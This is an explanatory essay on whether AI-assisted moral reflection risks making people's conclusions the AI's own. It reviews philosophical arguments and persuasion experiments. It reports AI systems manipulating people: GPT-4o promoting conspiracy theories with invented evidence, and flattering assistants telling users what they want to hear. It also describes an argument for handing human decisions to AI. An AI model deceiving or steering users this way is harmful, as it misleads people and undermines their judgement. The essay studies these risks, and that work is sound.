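# AI persuasion as a risk when moral deliberation is speeded up with AI help

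## The proposal to speed up moral deliberation with AI

AI-assisted moral deliberation is the use of artificial intelligence to help people work out what is right and what they should value. Some philosophers and AI researchers propose that humanity use it to do centuries' worth of moral thinking in years or even months, and only then decide what it wants from the long-term future. The proposal comes mostly from writers around effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, and from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might handle the arrival of very capable AI. The main worry here is persuasion. AI systems can change people's minds in conversation, and an assistant that does so quickly and lastingly might supply the moral conclusions that people had meant to reach themselves with its help.

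### Why anyone would want moral thinking to go faster

The case for the proposal starts from past moral mistakes. Immanuel Kant was an early proponent of universal democracy, but he also thought that women had no place in civil society and that some races had more moral worth than others. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, use Kant to introduce an interview with the Oxford philosopher Will MacAskill, whose own example is Aristotle. Aristotle thought hard about ethics all his life and still defended slavery, arguing that some people could not have good lives without it. MacAskill infers that people today probably hold equally bad views without noticing. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay in favour of the proposal, applies the point to space settlement. If humanity had settled other planets a few hundred years ago, it might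 have taken slavery along. Sixty years ago it would have taken segregation, and today it might take factory farming.

Societies have usually been slow to correct such errors. Jeremy Bentham argued for women's right to vote, but Britain did not give women the vote on equal terms with men until 1928, ninety-six years after he died. Some of his writing on sexual freedom was so controversial that it was still unpublished two centuries later.

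There may be less time for moral deliberation in future. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could drive a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the research effort that AI systems could supply was growing about 25-fold a year by the paper's estimate. Once AI contributes as much research effort as humans do, the total grows at close to the AI rate.

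People would not speed up along with the technology. In the paper's thought experiment, the years from 1925 to 2025 bring all the same inventions, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, roughly a tenth of normal waking time. If the same history instead ran ten times faster, John F. Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum in the Cuban Missile Crisis. MacAskill said in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, that he expected governments to fall further behind than companies because of worries about data privacy, procurement rules and the legitimacy of handing political power to machines.

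Some decisions made in such a decade would be hard to reverse, such as who owns resources in space and what rights digital beings have. This danger is usually called lock-in, a choice of values or institutions that later generations cannot easily undo. Lock-in can happen in stages. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* gives the example of a world government that can secure its position for only ten years, then uses those years to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure forty.

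So the argument for haste depends heavily on a forecast. If progress turns out slower, or if governments find ways to keep the largest decisions open, moral thinking can carry on at its old pace. Society could also respond to fast technology by slowing it down, which MacAskill recommends alongside faster deliberation.

### From 10,000 years to a few months

The proposal grew out of an idea for a very slow process. In the 2018 interview, MacAskill described what he called the long reflection, a period in which humanity works out what it should value before taking irreversible steps. It would begin once people had reduced the risk of extinction to almost nothing and knew far more about the world than they do now. They would then debate what is worth having before settling the stars or building civilisation in any one way. He imagined perhaps 10 billion people working on this for 10,000 years.

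He compared it to the time a sensible person spends thinking before choosing a career. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is the same share of its lifespan as about seven hours of an eighty-year life. In the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, a podcast interview from the same year, he thought a million years might be reasonable too. He also said it was very unlikely that things would actually go this way. A research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), gives a figure of "perhaps tens of thousands of years".

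By 2024 the proposed length had fallen sharply. Aldred (2024) reported in *Long Reflection Reading List* that people in the field were taking seriously, in unpublished discussions, a reflection lasting "just weeks", with very fast AI systems doing most of the thinking. In January 2026, MacAskill's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, published by Forethought, set out the broader idea of viatopia, a halfway state of society that is on track for a future close to the best possible one, whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection is one form viatopia could take. But MacAskill warns in a footnote against assuming that viatopia must last long, because superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at everything) could supply so much thinking that reflection "might not need to last very long in calendar time".

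*Bootstrapping to Viatopia* describes a possible short version, in which the country that leads in AI invites representatives from every other country to spend one month writing a constitution for a world with advanced AI. If a month is too short, they adopt a temporary constitution for a year and keep talking. The process might take months, or thousands of years if people insist on doing all the reflecting themselves. Some government might agree to hold a one-month convention, but it is hard to imagine one agreeing to a pause of several centuries.

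This change between 2018 and 2026 reflects a new assumption about who does the work, not anything learned about moral thinking. Ten billion people thinking for 10,000 years comes to 100 trillion person-years. If the same amount of thinking had to fit into one year, the roughly eight billion people now alive could do about one part in 12,000 of it, even if they did nothing else, and machines would have to do the rest. The total might not need to be so large, but on a timetable of months people would do very little of the reflecting. Torges (2026) objects to this in *How long is the long reflection?*, arguing that AI can speed up learning but not the slower process of coming to value different things.

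### Letting an AI work it out, or asking it for help

There are two quite different ways to use AI for moral deliberation. One is extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. An AI computes what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, then acts on the result, so living people do not have to do the thinking. MacAskill told the Future of Life Institute that the idea had always seemed "under-defined" to him. People's actual preferences have gaps and probably contradict one another, so the outcome depends on how the AI fills the gaps and resolves the contradictions. He was harsher about a cruder version, in which people simply tell very clever AI systems to figure out what is right and then do it. He called that "quite a reckless thing to do", even though he has sympathy for the view that moral questions have true answers. He preferred assisted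 reflection, in which AI systems do moral philosophy, offer arguments and perhaps create new experiences for people to learn from, while people make the judgements themselves or hand them over very gradually. The worry about persuasion applies to assisted reflection because an AI that advises people affects the outcome by changing what they think, whereas an AI that computes the answer does not need to convince anybody.

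People already reflect with AI help in a small, unplanned way. In an interview recorded in February 2026, MacAskill told Wiblin that people go to AI systems for therapy, political information and advice on how to act, and that he expects them to hand over more of their decisions as their trust grows. He would prefer AI that nudges people a little to a perfectly neutral tool, as long as they would approve of the nudges if they thought about it and the nudges don't favour one particular moral view. Wiblin replied that many people find the prospect creepy, since a user who does not share the developer's values would have to wonder how the AI was pushing them around in each answer.

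### Persuasion, manipulation and epistemic autonomy

Persuasion means changing someone's belief or attitude through communication, whether or not the reasons are good. A dentist who talks a patient into a filling by showing him an X-ray has persuaded him, and so has a friend who then talks him out of it with a bad argument.

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. For example, a shop assistant manipulates a customer by saying that only one pair of shoes is left when ten more pairs are in the stockroom.

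Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, separates the two more sharply, reserving the word persuasion for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. This distinction is useful in principle but hard to apply to experimental results. A researcher who surveys people before and after a conversation can see that their answers changed, but somebody has to read the conversation to judge whether the reasons justified the change.

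Epistemic autonomy is a person's ability to form and revise beliefs by assessing reasons for themselves. Someone exercises it when they read a glowing review of a vacuum cleaner, look up the reviewer, find that the manufacturer paid for the review, and reconsider. People can lose some of this ability without anyone deceiving them. A man who always asks the same well-informed friend about money may get good answers for years and gradually stop being able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

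Persuasion is not bad in itself. Bentham tried to persuade people, and so did the campaigners against slavery. Forethought's list of what viatopia might need includes public deliberation in which better arguments win out over time, and an argument can only win by changing minds. So showing that AI systems persuade people is not enough to show that their persuasion is dangerous. That depends in large part on whether an equally skilled advocate of the opposite view would have moved people just as far.

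### How researchers measure a change of mind

Most experiments on AI persuasion follow the same basic plan. Suppose 1,000 people rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agree that eating meat is wrong. Researchers randomly split them into two equal groups. One group spends ten minutes with an AI system that argues that eating meat is wrong, while the control group chats with the same system about holiday plans. Everyone then rates the claim again. If the average rises from 40 to 52 in the first group and from 40 to 42 in the control group, the researchers subtract the control group's 2-point rise and attribute the other 10 points to the argument, because ratings drift a little when people answer the same question twice.

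A shift of ten points is realistic. Simon reports that views on political issues moved by about that much in a study with more than 42,000 participants, by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere. He compares this to someone who walks into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talks to the barman, and leaves lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers vary within a group. If people's ratings of meat-eating have an SD of 25 points, a shift of 10 points is 0.4 SD. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that shift would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 66% of it. On a question where people mostly agree and the SD is only 10, the same 10 points would move that person above 84% of the group.

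Both units describe averages, which don't show how the change is distributed. An average shift of ten points might mean that everybody moved by ten, or that one person in five moved by fifty and the others didn't move. The two outcomes would be very different for a society trying to settle its values.

A rating taken straight after a conversation may reflect politeness, or an argument whose effect will soon fade. Researchers therefore use follow-up surveys to ask the same people the same question days or months later, as they did two months after AI conversations about conspiracy theories. Some participants never reply to the follow-up, and if they differ from those who do, the later figure can be misleading.

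When someone gives up a false belief about a historical event, researchers can check the facts and call the change an improvement. When someone moves 10 points on whether eating meat is wrong, there is no agreed answer to check against, and no survey design removes this difficulty. The score would be the same whether the person had understood something or merely talked to a fluent advocate. Faster moral reflection would consist of many such changes and end in lasting decisions, which raises the question of how much a conclusion reached quickly with an assistant's help depends on the person and how much on the assistant.

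## The argument that fast assisted reflection becomes the AI's own

The worry about persuasion comes down to a short argument:

1. To fit years of moral reflection into months, an AI assistant has to choose most of the considerations that a person sees.
2. The person cannot check those choices at that pace.
3. An assistant can move people towards either side of a moral question by choosing differently.
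4. So the conclusion that a person reaches depends mainly on the assistant.

Reflection of this kind would be AI-authored, meaning that its outcome would depend mainly on which assistant a person used or how someone set it up, and little on the person. Suppose a woman spends three months with an AI assistant deciding whether it is wrong to create digital minds that enjoy serving people. She reads carefully, argues back and decides that it isn't. If another company's assistant would have led her to the opposite view and left her just as happy with her reasoning, she did less of the deciding than she thinks.

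The argument has a gap, because an assistant that can move people either way will not necessarily do so. The conclusion follows only if the assistants people use differ enough in which arguments they choose, or if someone sets one up to push a particular view. If every assistant picked the arguments a well-read, fair-minded friend would pick, people could rely on them heavily and it would hardly matter which one they used.

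### Choosing the considerations and checking them

Suppose someone would ordinarily give a moral question five hours a week for ten years, or 2,600 hours. If she has only three months, even at forty hours a week she gets 520 hours, a fifth as much. Somebody has to choose which fifth of the reading and conversation she gets, or summarise all of it, and a summary also leaves things out.

People have always relied on others to raise considerations for them to reflect on. But someone who reflects over ten years would hear from many people who disagree with one another, and a good book at twenty-five might correct what a bad teacher taught her at twenty. Someone using an AI assistant can limit how much it chooses for her by bringing her own questions or asking for the best case against what it has just told her. So an AI need not choose most of the considerations if people control the agenda and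 use it to look things up, but it is hard to see how they would manage that in a reflection lasting weeks.

Nobody has to check all of an assistant's factual claims to catch it making false ones. If one in ten is false, someone who checks thirty at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one false claim. Omissions are much harder to notice. An assistant that gives thirty true facts about factory farming, all of them about the price of food, would pass this test.

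People may also stop checking because the assistant has earned their trust on other matters. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from around 2021, imagines an assistant that is reliably right about everyday matters, where users soon notice mistakes. They come to trust it more than their friends on questions where they can't check its answers, and they let it filter their news. The essay gives a 30% chance that such assistants would be possible at least a year before AI that can plan strategically over long periods, though it calls its numbers "very made-up". A man whose assistant has been right about train times, tax forms and his daughter's rash has some reason to trust it about his mortgage, but less reason to trust it about what his daughter owes him when he is old.

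Torges expects deference to spread through society in much the same way. AI systems would repeatedly prove right, and people who deferred to them early would do better than those who held back, so heavy or even complete deference would become normal. Most societies already defer to experts. He notes that people could defer completely in an instant but would need much longer to understand what the AI had found.

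### Moving people to either side

Researchers have shifted people's views in both directions by telling an AI system which side to argue for, so there is little doubt that AI can persuade people, but it is unclear how much. *Risks from AI persuasion*, written before those experiments, gives some reasons to expect limits. Evolution should have left few easy ways to manipulate people, because ancestors who were easy to manipulate would have done badly. Political canvassers seem to have very small effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched the party they leaned towards between 2011 and 2017. But canvassers get only a few minutes with each person, and someone who talks to an assistant every day might be more like a person with a charismatic and opinionated spouse.

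Moral reflection itself might protect people. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written for years about how AI could affect moral thinking, counts it among humans' built-in safety mechanisms. One of his readers felt instead that reflection can lead anywhere and that instincts keep people safe. In the reader's example, someone's grand theory of society implies that a whole class of people must die to bring about a golden age, and their only reason to doubt it is a gut feeling that killing so many people is wrong. If the reader is right, gut feelings limit how far an AI assistant can lead people by argument. But gut feelings also have a poor record. For much of the twentieth century, many white Americans felt in their gut that interracial marriage was wrong.

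Dai is less confident that people's values would hold up under unfamiliar arguments. He compares those values to machine-learning systems, which often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from. For example, software that reliably recognises school buses may fail on a photograph with a faint pattern added. A person's moral judgement may likewise work well in the situations she grew up with and badly elsewhere. An AI that produces thousands of arguments could produce some that make her judgement fail, even if nobody meant it to.

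### The swap comparison

To measure how much a conclusion depends on the assistant, researchers could randomly give similar people different assistants, ask everyone the same moral question afterwards, and see how much their conclusions differ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person starts at 50 on a 100-point scale of agreement that eating meat is wrong. She would end at 62 with one assistant and at 44 with another. The midpoint of these outcomes is 53, so they share a shift of 3 points from where she began. Each outcome is 9 points from the midpoint, so the assistant-dependent shift is 9 points. A real study would use group averages for both end points, because nobody can have a first conversation with both assistants.

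The shared 3 points could come from facts that both assistants mentioned, or from drift in the ratings, which also happens in control groups. They could also come from a bias that both assistants have, which the comparison would not reveal.

An assistant-dependent shift of 9 points is large, but it does not make the conclusions AI-authored. If final ratings still have an SD of 25 points within each group, the choice of assistant accounts for only about 11% of the variance in all final ratings (81 out of 81 + 625, since variance is the square of the SD). Most of the rest reflects differences between people. If the SD within each group shrank to 5 points, the assistant's share would rise to about 76%, and it would be fair to call the conclusions AI-authored.

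A much smaller share can still decide a vote. If people vote to ban meat whenever their rating is above 50, and ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 25, the ban gets about 68% of the vote with one assistant and about 41% with the other. Individual voters would still differ mostly for their own reasons, but if a convention has a month to write a constitution, the choice of assistant could decide the outcome.

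The results depend heavily on the instructions researchers give the assistants. If one assistant is told to argue against eating meat and the other to defend it, an 18-point gap between the groups shows how far the technology can steer people, but not what happens when someone asks an ordinary assistant to help her think. To learn that, researchers would have to compare different companies' assistants, all given the same instruction to be even-handed. Those might leave people at 54 and 52, with the same shared shift of 3 points but an assistant-dependent shift of only 1. The result for assistants that argue a side is still a useful warning, because whoever controls an assistant can change its instructions, and users may not notice.

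Average ratings would also fail to detect flattery. *Risks from AI persuasion* warns that companies may train assistants on customer feedback, which rewards telling people what they want to hear. Such an assistant might move one person from 40 to 30 and another from 60 to 70. The average would stay at 50, and switching to another flattering assistant would change nothing. Their conclusions would depend on where they started, so they would not be AI-authored, but neither person would have reflected much.

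### Learning and becoming

The argument so far assumes that moral reflection could go quickly with enough help. Torges thinks that only part of it can. He divides reflection into learning and becoming. Learning means forming more accurate beliefs about matters of fact, as in science or mathematics, and AI can speed it up enormously by producing evidence and arguments in parallel. Becoming means changing what one values and how one decides. He considers becoming the most valuable part of the long reflection, and he thinks it takes engagement, experience and practice, which happen on the timescale of a human life.

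Torges supports this with a thought experiment. An AI scans his brain, runs a vast number of simulations of him, and reports what a wiser version of him would want. It might report that he would come to value a particular crystalline structure above all else, or that he would lose his thirst for revenge. Hearing this would not make him value the structure or stop wanting revenge, because only the simulated versions of him went through the reflection that caused those changes. Different ways of simulating reflection might also give different answers, and he sees no privileged way to choose between them.

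Having the AI predict what he will decide doesn't help either. He hears the prediction before he chooses, so it is accurate only if it still holds after he has heard it. If he would have made that choice anyway, the prediction has not sped up his reflection. Otherwise he makes it because the AI predicted it, and the AI has decided for him.

He could hand the decision to an AI, but then he would have to choose which one. One AI might pursue what he would value after long reflection, another might pursue what is morally right whether he likes it or not, and a third might pursue what he values today. Choosing among them raises the same question he was trying to hand over.

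Part of this argument would change under moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. Torges accepts that AI could speed up the discovery of moral facts, if there are any. But people would still have to care about those facts, some of which might seem alien or abhorrent at first.

The line between learning and becoming is hard to draw in practice, because values rest partly on facts. A woman who eats lobster because she thinks lobsters can't feel pain may stop the day she reads good evidence that they can. Torges could call this learning, since the woman already disliked causing pain. But much moral change may be like this. Aristotle's defence of slavery, for example, relied partly on a factual mistake. An AI that only helped people learn could therefore still change their moral judgements quickly.

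Other cases are less clear. A man who loves wilderness learns that most young wild animals die soon after birth, many of them painfully. This fact doesn't settle whether he should go on loving it or wish that someone would intervene. He may need years to work out how he feels, or he may know by the evening. People sometimes change what they care about very quickly, after a birth or a week in hospital, so becoming may take far less than a lifetime. Torges argues for a view of what becoming requires, but doesn't measure how long it takes. Dai has speculated that AI could speed up philosophy more than science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments. That is plausible for producing arguments, but much less plausible for coming to live by them.

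So the distinction is probably a matter of degree, but it shows where persuasion is most worrying. When people are working out what to value, Torges sees AI as a possible mentor, coach, friend or artist that can encourage, inspire and warn them. Mentors and friends are among the most powerful persuaders people meet. Torges says that people will have to learn to tell whether an AI's influence serves or undermines them, as they already do with one another, but learning this about a friend often takes years.

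### How much value bad deliberation could lose

Two people who have long thought about this problem disagree about its size. In 2021 Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what their operators intend), proposed keeping deliberation separate from competition. Dai asked him what fraction of the future's potential value would be lost because people failed to deliberate correctly. His concerns included people falling for bad ideas and then asking their AI systems to lock those ideas in. Dai guessed that the loss would "easily" be more than 50%. Christiano guessed about 10% from easy failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% from hard ones.

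They disagreed mainly about whether people recover from bad ideas. Dai asked why Christiano's figures implied that almost everyone eventually does. Several people close to Dai had become sure that the 2020 US election was stolen, and he could not talk them out of it. He also suggested that beliefs, like clothes, serve partly as signals to other people, so standards of reasoning can drift at random as fashions do. Christiano saw little evidence that whole societies get permanently stuck. Dai conceded that he had no direct evidence of permanence either, since nobody can see into the far future.

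Christiano still worried about the problem, which he rated as comparable in importance to AI alignment but thought received a tenth to a hundredth as much investment. He thought most of the risk from easy failures came from people's ability to lock in a poor view, and he was inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible.

These are guesses, and no data would settle them soon. But people need time to recover from bad ideas, and fast reflection followed by lock-in would take that time away. If recovery takes twenty years, many people will still believe a bad idea when a six-month process ends in binding decisions. Christiano's lower figure is easier to accept if the world keeps its largest decisions open.

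*Risks from AI persuasion* describes how AI could also make recovery less likely. Religions and political movements already compete for followers, but they pass on their ideas imperfectly, and children often drift away from their parents' beliefs. Very persuasive AI could help them pass on their ideas more exactly, which would favour ideologies that spread aggressively. People who feared manipulation by somebody else's AI would then have a reason to limit their children to material that matched their own beliefs. In the extreme case, society would split into groups that could no longer learn from one another.

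The essay nevertheless estimates that persuasion, as a problem distinct from alignment, is roughly a tenth as large as more standard alignment failures. It suggests that persuasion may be more dangerous after people have solved alignment in a narrow sense, if they are still not good enough at philosophy to protect their own reflection. Dai likewise argues that even an aligned AI could speed up progress in a bad direction, compared with a world without AI. Users might ask for reassurance or for help persuading their neighbours, and an assistant might do exactly what they asked.

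### The case for letting the AI decide

Some people would be glad if the conclusions were the AI's own. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that humanity should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that think carefully about ethics and change their values in response to good arguments. Bentham's Bulldog is the pseudonym of Matthew Adelstein, an ethics blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought.

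He thinks AI could be wiser and kinder than people as well as cleverer and faster. Evolution shaped humans without regard for morality, whereas developers can aim for virtue from the start. He also guesses that a future without moral direction, which he expects if people keep control, would have less than a tenth of the value of a sensible compromise between moral views. That compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future. By these guesses, people who kept control would lose more than 99% of the possible value.

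Bentham's Bulldog thinks that letting people consult AI and keep the final say is acceptable only as a temporary stage. He argues that if AI makes better decisions than people, it will usually be right when the two disagree. He compares a human veto to letting a complete amateur overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. He also thinks people would tend to refuse the advice they most needed, because they have already made the moral changes they minded least. Those who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it, and he expects people to respond even less to an AI that tells them to worry about wild animal suffering.

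He would not hand anything over yet. He first wants strong evidence that the AI systems are not scheming, that they are good at philosophy, and that their values are consistent but still open to change. They should also have made good decisions where less is at stake, such as running a company. If the handover comes early, people should have a legal way to take back control.

On this view, AI authorship is not a defect if the AI reasons better. A patient who accepts a good doctor's diagnosis need not be troubled that he didn't reach it himself. Human authorship is also less impressive than it sounds, because people get much of their morality from the place and family they grew up in. A swap comparison between countries might well show bigger gaps than one between assistants.

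But a person who hands a decision over to an AI knows that she has done so, and she can ask for evidence that the AI decides well. If her assistant instead supplies her conclusion without her noticing, she believes she worked it out herself and has no reason to ask. The case for handing decisions over therefore does little to excuse assisted reflection whose conclusions turn out to be the AI's. That case also depends on somebody being able to tell that the AI reasons better.

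### Judging moral arguments

Chess is a poor comparison here because an amateur can see that Carlsen wins without understanding his moves. An AI that reasoned better about ethics than any human would have no comparable wins to show. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that ethics does not seem verifiable the way many other subjects are, and leaves his full answer to a later essay. For now, he suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI has overtaken the best humans, or building benchmarks for philosophy. He thinks the odds of success are decent. Even if it fails, he expects an upgraded version of Anthropic's model Claude to make better decisions than people do.

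It would be hard to tell from a survey of philosophers whether an AI reasons well or is just good at convincing philosophers. An engineer who persuades her colleagues to accept a bad bridge design will find out when the bridge cracks, but the flaws in a philosopher's theory may never be discovered in his lifetime if his colleagues find it convincing.

In an interview for Forethought's podcast, Adelstein and Fin Moorhouse discussed whether anyone could recognise superhuman philosophy. One idea was to train several AI systems with different rules for forming beliefs and see whether they still reach the same conclusions, which would be a kind of swap comparison between systems. Agreement would be more impressive than it would be between models with near-identical training, though the systems might still share a mistake. Moorhouse was sceptical that AI systems could evaluate their own philosophy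 well enough for such schemes to work. They also discussed the opposite danger, that developers might remove any moral reasoning that looked weird to them and lock in something mediocre.

The lack of an agreed test is also a problem for supporters of assisted reflection. If nobody can judge an AI's moral reasoning well enough to hand decisions to it, then people who take its advice cannot judge that advice either, and they have the same trouble with their own conclusions. Keeping humans in charge lets the disagreement last longer, which helps if some of the people who disagree turn out to be right, but it does not solve the problem of judging moral reasoning.

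Dai would rather work out what good philosophical reasoning is before AI gets much more persuasive. In a later exchange about superhuman persuasion, he called for research on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it correctly, and for a pause in AI development, presumably of several decades, to give people time for that research. AI could then help people spot errors in their own reasoning and resist manipulative arguments. One participant objected that many people would judge any such theory by whether it contradicted something they already believed, and that the only techniques that could win them over would work just as well for a false theory.

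Another participant doubted that there is a good theory to find. Dai agreed that there might not be one but thought this would be very strange. People would then have no agreed way to tell how good an argument is in most or all of philosophy, even with unlimited time and computing power. He added that lots of people call morality subjective, but almost nobody thinks that this claim is itself subjective.

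## How a short AI conversation changes a factual belief

The clearest evidence on how AI changes minds comes from factual beliefs, because people can often check factual claims but have no agreed way to check moral arguments. The best-known experiment deals with conspiracy theories. Psychologists had mostly explained belief in these theories by the needs it meets, such as a wish to feel in control or to be unusual, and expected contrary evidence to make little difference.

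Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested another explanation in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, that believers had never heard a good answer to their own evidence. If a man thinks NASA faked the moon landing because the flag seems to wave in the photographs, a leaflet about rocket fuel doesn't address his reason. Dollman (2025) reanalysed the experiment in *Debunkbot Analysis* and called it an important methodological advance, because earlier research on corrections had mostly used fixed materials.

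### Three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo

The researchers ran two main experiments with American adults recruited online. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible and gave the evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into one sentence, and the participant rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the sentence was true. A rating of 50 meant "uncertain", and the researchers dropped anyone who rated their theory below that.

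A random 60% of the remaining participants then discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo. The model had their reasons and rating, and instructions to persuade them that the theory was wrong. The other 40% talked with it about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether they preferred dogs or cats. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. The conversations had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average, and the model's replies often ran to hundreds of words. Afterwards, everyone rated their sentence again.

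Belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who had discussed their theory than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. The headline figure of about 20% is the fall as a share of the starting rating. Someone who starts at 80 and drops by a fifth ends at 64, and so still thinks the theory is probably true. But in the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below 50, compared with 2% of the control group.

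The conversations had less effect on people who said their theory was extremely important to them, but even their belief changed by about 6 points. On theories about fraud in the 2020 US presidential election, the effect was about 11 points. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied fraud claims separately in *Dialogues on Democracy*, with 1,802 Republicans who believed them. Talking with an AI lowered their confidence more than simply reading that the claim was incorrect. The firmest believers changed most, perhaps partly because their confidence had more room to drop.

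These results are relevant to the disagreement between Dai and Christiano about whether people recover from bad ideas. An AI might have done better than Dai at changing the minds of the people close to him who thought the 2020 election was stolen, though people who take surveys for money are probably easier to persuade.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) report in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the conversations also reduced conspiracy beliefs when participants thought the AI was a human. *Just the facts* (2025) tested eight versions of the treatment, and the effect persisted despite most of the changes to the conversations.

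### Beliefs that nobody had discussed

The conversations also weakened belief in other conspiracy theories. Participants in the first experiment had rated 15 popular theories at the start. Their average belief in the ones they already believed fell by 9.4 points after a conversation about their chosen theory, compared with 3.3 points in the control group. Some of this difference remained two months later. In the second experiment, participants also became more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory.

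After a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, some Democrats thought the attempt was fake, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 US adults in the days that followed. Five-turn conversations with an AI reduced these beliefs by 0.38 SD compared with control groups, which either discussed something irrelevant or read a fact sheet. Two months later, after a second attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked to the AI about the first attempt were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about the second.

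The researchers favour the explanation that people may have learned to be more careful with evidence. That would be a good result for assisted reflection. But spillover also lets an assistant change beliefs a person never discussed with it, which makes its influence harder to notice.

An AI could have won people over with falsehoods, so the accuracy of its arguments matters too. Costello, Pennycook and Rand hired a professional fact-checker to examine all 128 claims the model made in a set of example conversations covering the 11 main types of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 true, one misleading and none false.

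Only 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control programme. Talking to the AI did not measurably lower their belief. Their belief rose by an estimated 6.5 points, but with so few people the estimate could be off by more than 40 points in either direction.

Even a careful fact-checker may lack some of the facts about recent events. A 2026 version of the study on unfolding conspiracies includes a fact-checked summary of the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. According to the summary, the authorities had not yet revealed details of the suspect's motive, so an honest assistant would have had to leave that question open.

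### Errors in the 2024 paper

The American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*, gave the paper its Newcomb Cleveland Prize in February 2026. In June, *Science* issued an expression of concern, which alerts readers to a possible problem while the journal investigates. Phelan (2026) explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the screening rules in the article did not match those in the published analysis. A mistake in merging code had also added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers sent *Science* a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and size.

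Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the researchers themselves had told the journal about the problem a month earlier. On 29 September 2026 they posted corrected data in a public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. After proper screening, the first experiment had 748 participants and the second had 1,346. The main analyses used the 2,044 people with complete ratings, compared with 2,190 in the original abstract. Belief still fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted two months. The more detailed figures above, such as those for spillover, come from the 2024 manuscript and may differ slightly in the corrected data.

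A corrected analysis cannot reveal faults in how researchers collected the data, so new experiments are more reassuring. Political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. The main finding therefore looks solid, although the journal's checks missed errors in a prizewinning paper.

### An AI that argues for the conspiracy

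An assistant that can talk people out of false beliefs might also be able to talk them into some. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,996 Americans. To take part, people had to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate it between 25 and 75. They were then randomly assigned to talk to an AI instructed to argue for the theory or one instructed to argue against it. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the AI to make up evidence.

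The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with almost all of its safeguards removed. Belief started at an average of 55. It fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for it, and the difference in size could be due to chance. The second experiment used ordinary GPT-4o and found similar results, a fall of 12.9 points and a rise of 11.9. The safeguards made hardly any difference, since the ordinary model tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to.

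These shifts are slightly larger than one standard deviation, but the standard deviation at the start was only about 11 points because the researchers had excluded people with high or low ratings.

The design is close to a swap comparison, since it runs one model under two opposite instructions. In the first experiment, the shared shift was less than one point and the assistant-dependent shift was nearly 13 points. So, on average, whether undecided people moved towards the theory or away from it depended almost entirely on instructions they never saw. There was no control group, but in earlier experiments of this kind, people who chatted with an AI about something else barely changed their beliefs.

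An individual's confidence could change much more than the average. One participant was 49% confident that the government spreads chemtrails, supposed chemical trails from aircraft, to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o agreed and supplied invented evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation, in which GPT-4o corrected the false claims.

People also had a slightly better opinion of the AI that misled them than of the AI that argued against a conspiracy theory. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after conversations promoting a conspiracy theory, compared with 0.37 after conversations against one. Participants also rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger and gave it higher scores for providing new information (6.15 out of 10, against 5.14). Invented evidence is usually new to people.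 They found the misleading AI more collaborative as well, probably because it agreed with a theory they had chosen because they found it partly credible. They rated the two AIs as about equally unbiased.

The differences in trust are small, and the one in the second experiment could be due to chance. According to one sentence about the pooled data, people placed more trust in the AI that argued against conspiracy theories, but this looks like an error because it contradicts the paper's abstract and discussion. Either way, people did not reliably trust the AI less when it misled them. Someone who uses an AI assistant to help her reflect, and judges it by how much she seems to be learning, could therefore easily prefer the worse one.

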